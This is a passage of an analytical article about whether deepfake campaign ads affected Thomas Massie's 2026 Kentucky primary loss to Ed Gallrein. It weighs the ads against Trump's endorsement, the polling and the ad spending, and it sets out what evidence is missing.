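Trump's opposition to Massie is the leading alternative explanation for the result. In June 2025, before Gallrein entered the race and long before either deepfake appeared, a poll by Trump's longtime pollster McLaughlin & Associates showed an unnamed "Trump-endorsed Republican" beating Massie by 52% to 23%. The pollster's ties to Trump are reason for some suspicion, but the poll suggests that Massie was vulnerable from the start.

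Other Republicans who had crossed Trump also lost that spring, and their defeats can be explained without an ad like the "throuple" one against Massie. Senator Bill Cassidy, who had voted to convict Trump at his 2021 impeachment trial, came third in his Louisiana primary, and all but one of the Indiana state senators who had blocked Trump's redistricting plan lost to challengers he endorsed, according to Michigan Public's *Endorsed by Trump, Ed Gallrein defeats Rep. Thomas Massie*.

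Kentucky's Senate primary on the same day is another rough comparison. Trump's choice, Andy Barr, took 56% of the vote across Boone, Kenton and Campbell counties, where Gallrein took 54%. But Barr had ten opponents and no incumbent to beat, and he lost Oldham County, which Gallrein won, so Trump's endorsement doesn't fully explain the results.

The March rally alone does not seem to have been decisive. The Daily Beast reported that Massie still led in two polls the following month. Trump kept up the pressure, attacking Massie on social media and releasing a video the day before the vote, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth appeared with Gallrein.

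These attacks could draw on Massie's record of breaking with his party. *Trump gets revenge on Epstein rebel Thomas Massie in Kentucky GOP primary* (Bedayn and Lovan, 2026) describes voters who were tired of those breaks. Massie had to persuade people who liked Trump to ignore Trump's advice, and he brought in Representative Lauren Boebert and other Republicans to argue that a vote for Massie was not a vote against the president.

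The two sides spent similar amounts over the whole campaign, but Gallrein's side had a clear, though not overwhelming, advantage at the end. Advertising from May 11 onward totaled $9.6 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. On Gallrein's side, the pro-Israel group United Democracy Project spent $2.48 million, MAGA KY $2.25 million and his campaign roughly $360,000, for a total of about $5.1 million. On Massie's side, Kentucky 4th PAC spent $2.02 million and his campaign $1.86 million, for a total of about $3.9 million. The remaining $600,000 or so came from smaller groups whose spending is not broken down.

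Most of the ads that journalists described did not contain deepfakes. Voters also saw ads about Massie's votes, Gallrein's military service and Trump's endorsement, any of which could have mattered as much as the hotel scene. A group that spent nearly as much as MAGA KY ran the foxhole ad, a deepfake against Gallrein. If deepfakes move votes, that ad should have moved some toward Massie, and only the difference between the two ads' effects could have influenced the result.

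### The missing evidence

Nobody has published how much MAGA KY spent on the throuple ad or how many primary voters saw it. Even if the group had spent all of its $2.25 million from May 11 onward on the ad, that would have been less than a quarter of the advertising in the race during that period. AdImpact may have an estimate for this ad alone. Online views would be harder to interpret, because an ad shared across the country reaches mostly people who can't vote in northern Kentucky.

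Researchers also lack a comparison group of similar voters who did not see the ad. Television markets could provide one. Greenup County, at the district's eastern end, gets most of its television from around Huntington, West Virginia, not from Cincinnati or Louisville, where MAGA KY placed its first ad in 2025. Gallrein won 60% there, more than in any of the four big suburban counties. If the throuple ad didn't air in Greenup, his result there would be evidence against a large effect, but no published record shows whether it aired. Researchers would also have to account for Fox News, streaming and social media, which cross market borders, and for how Greenup's voters felt about Massie before the ads began.
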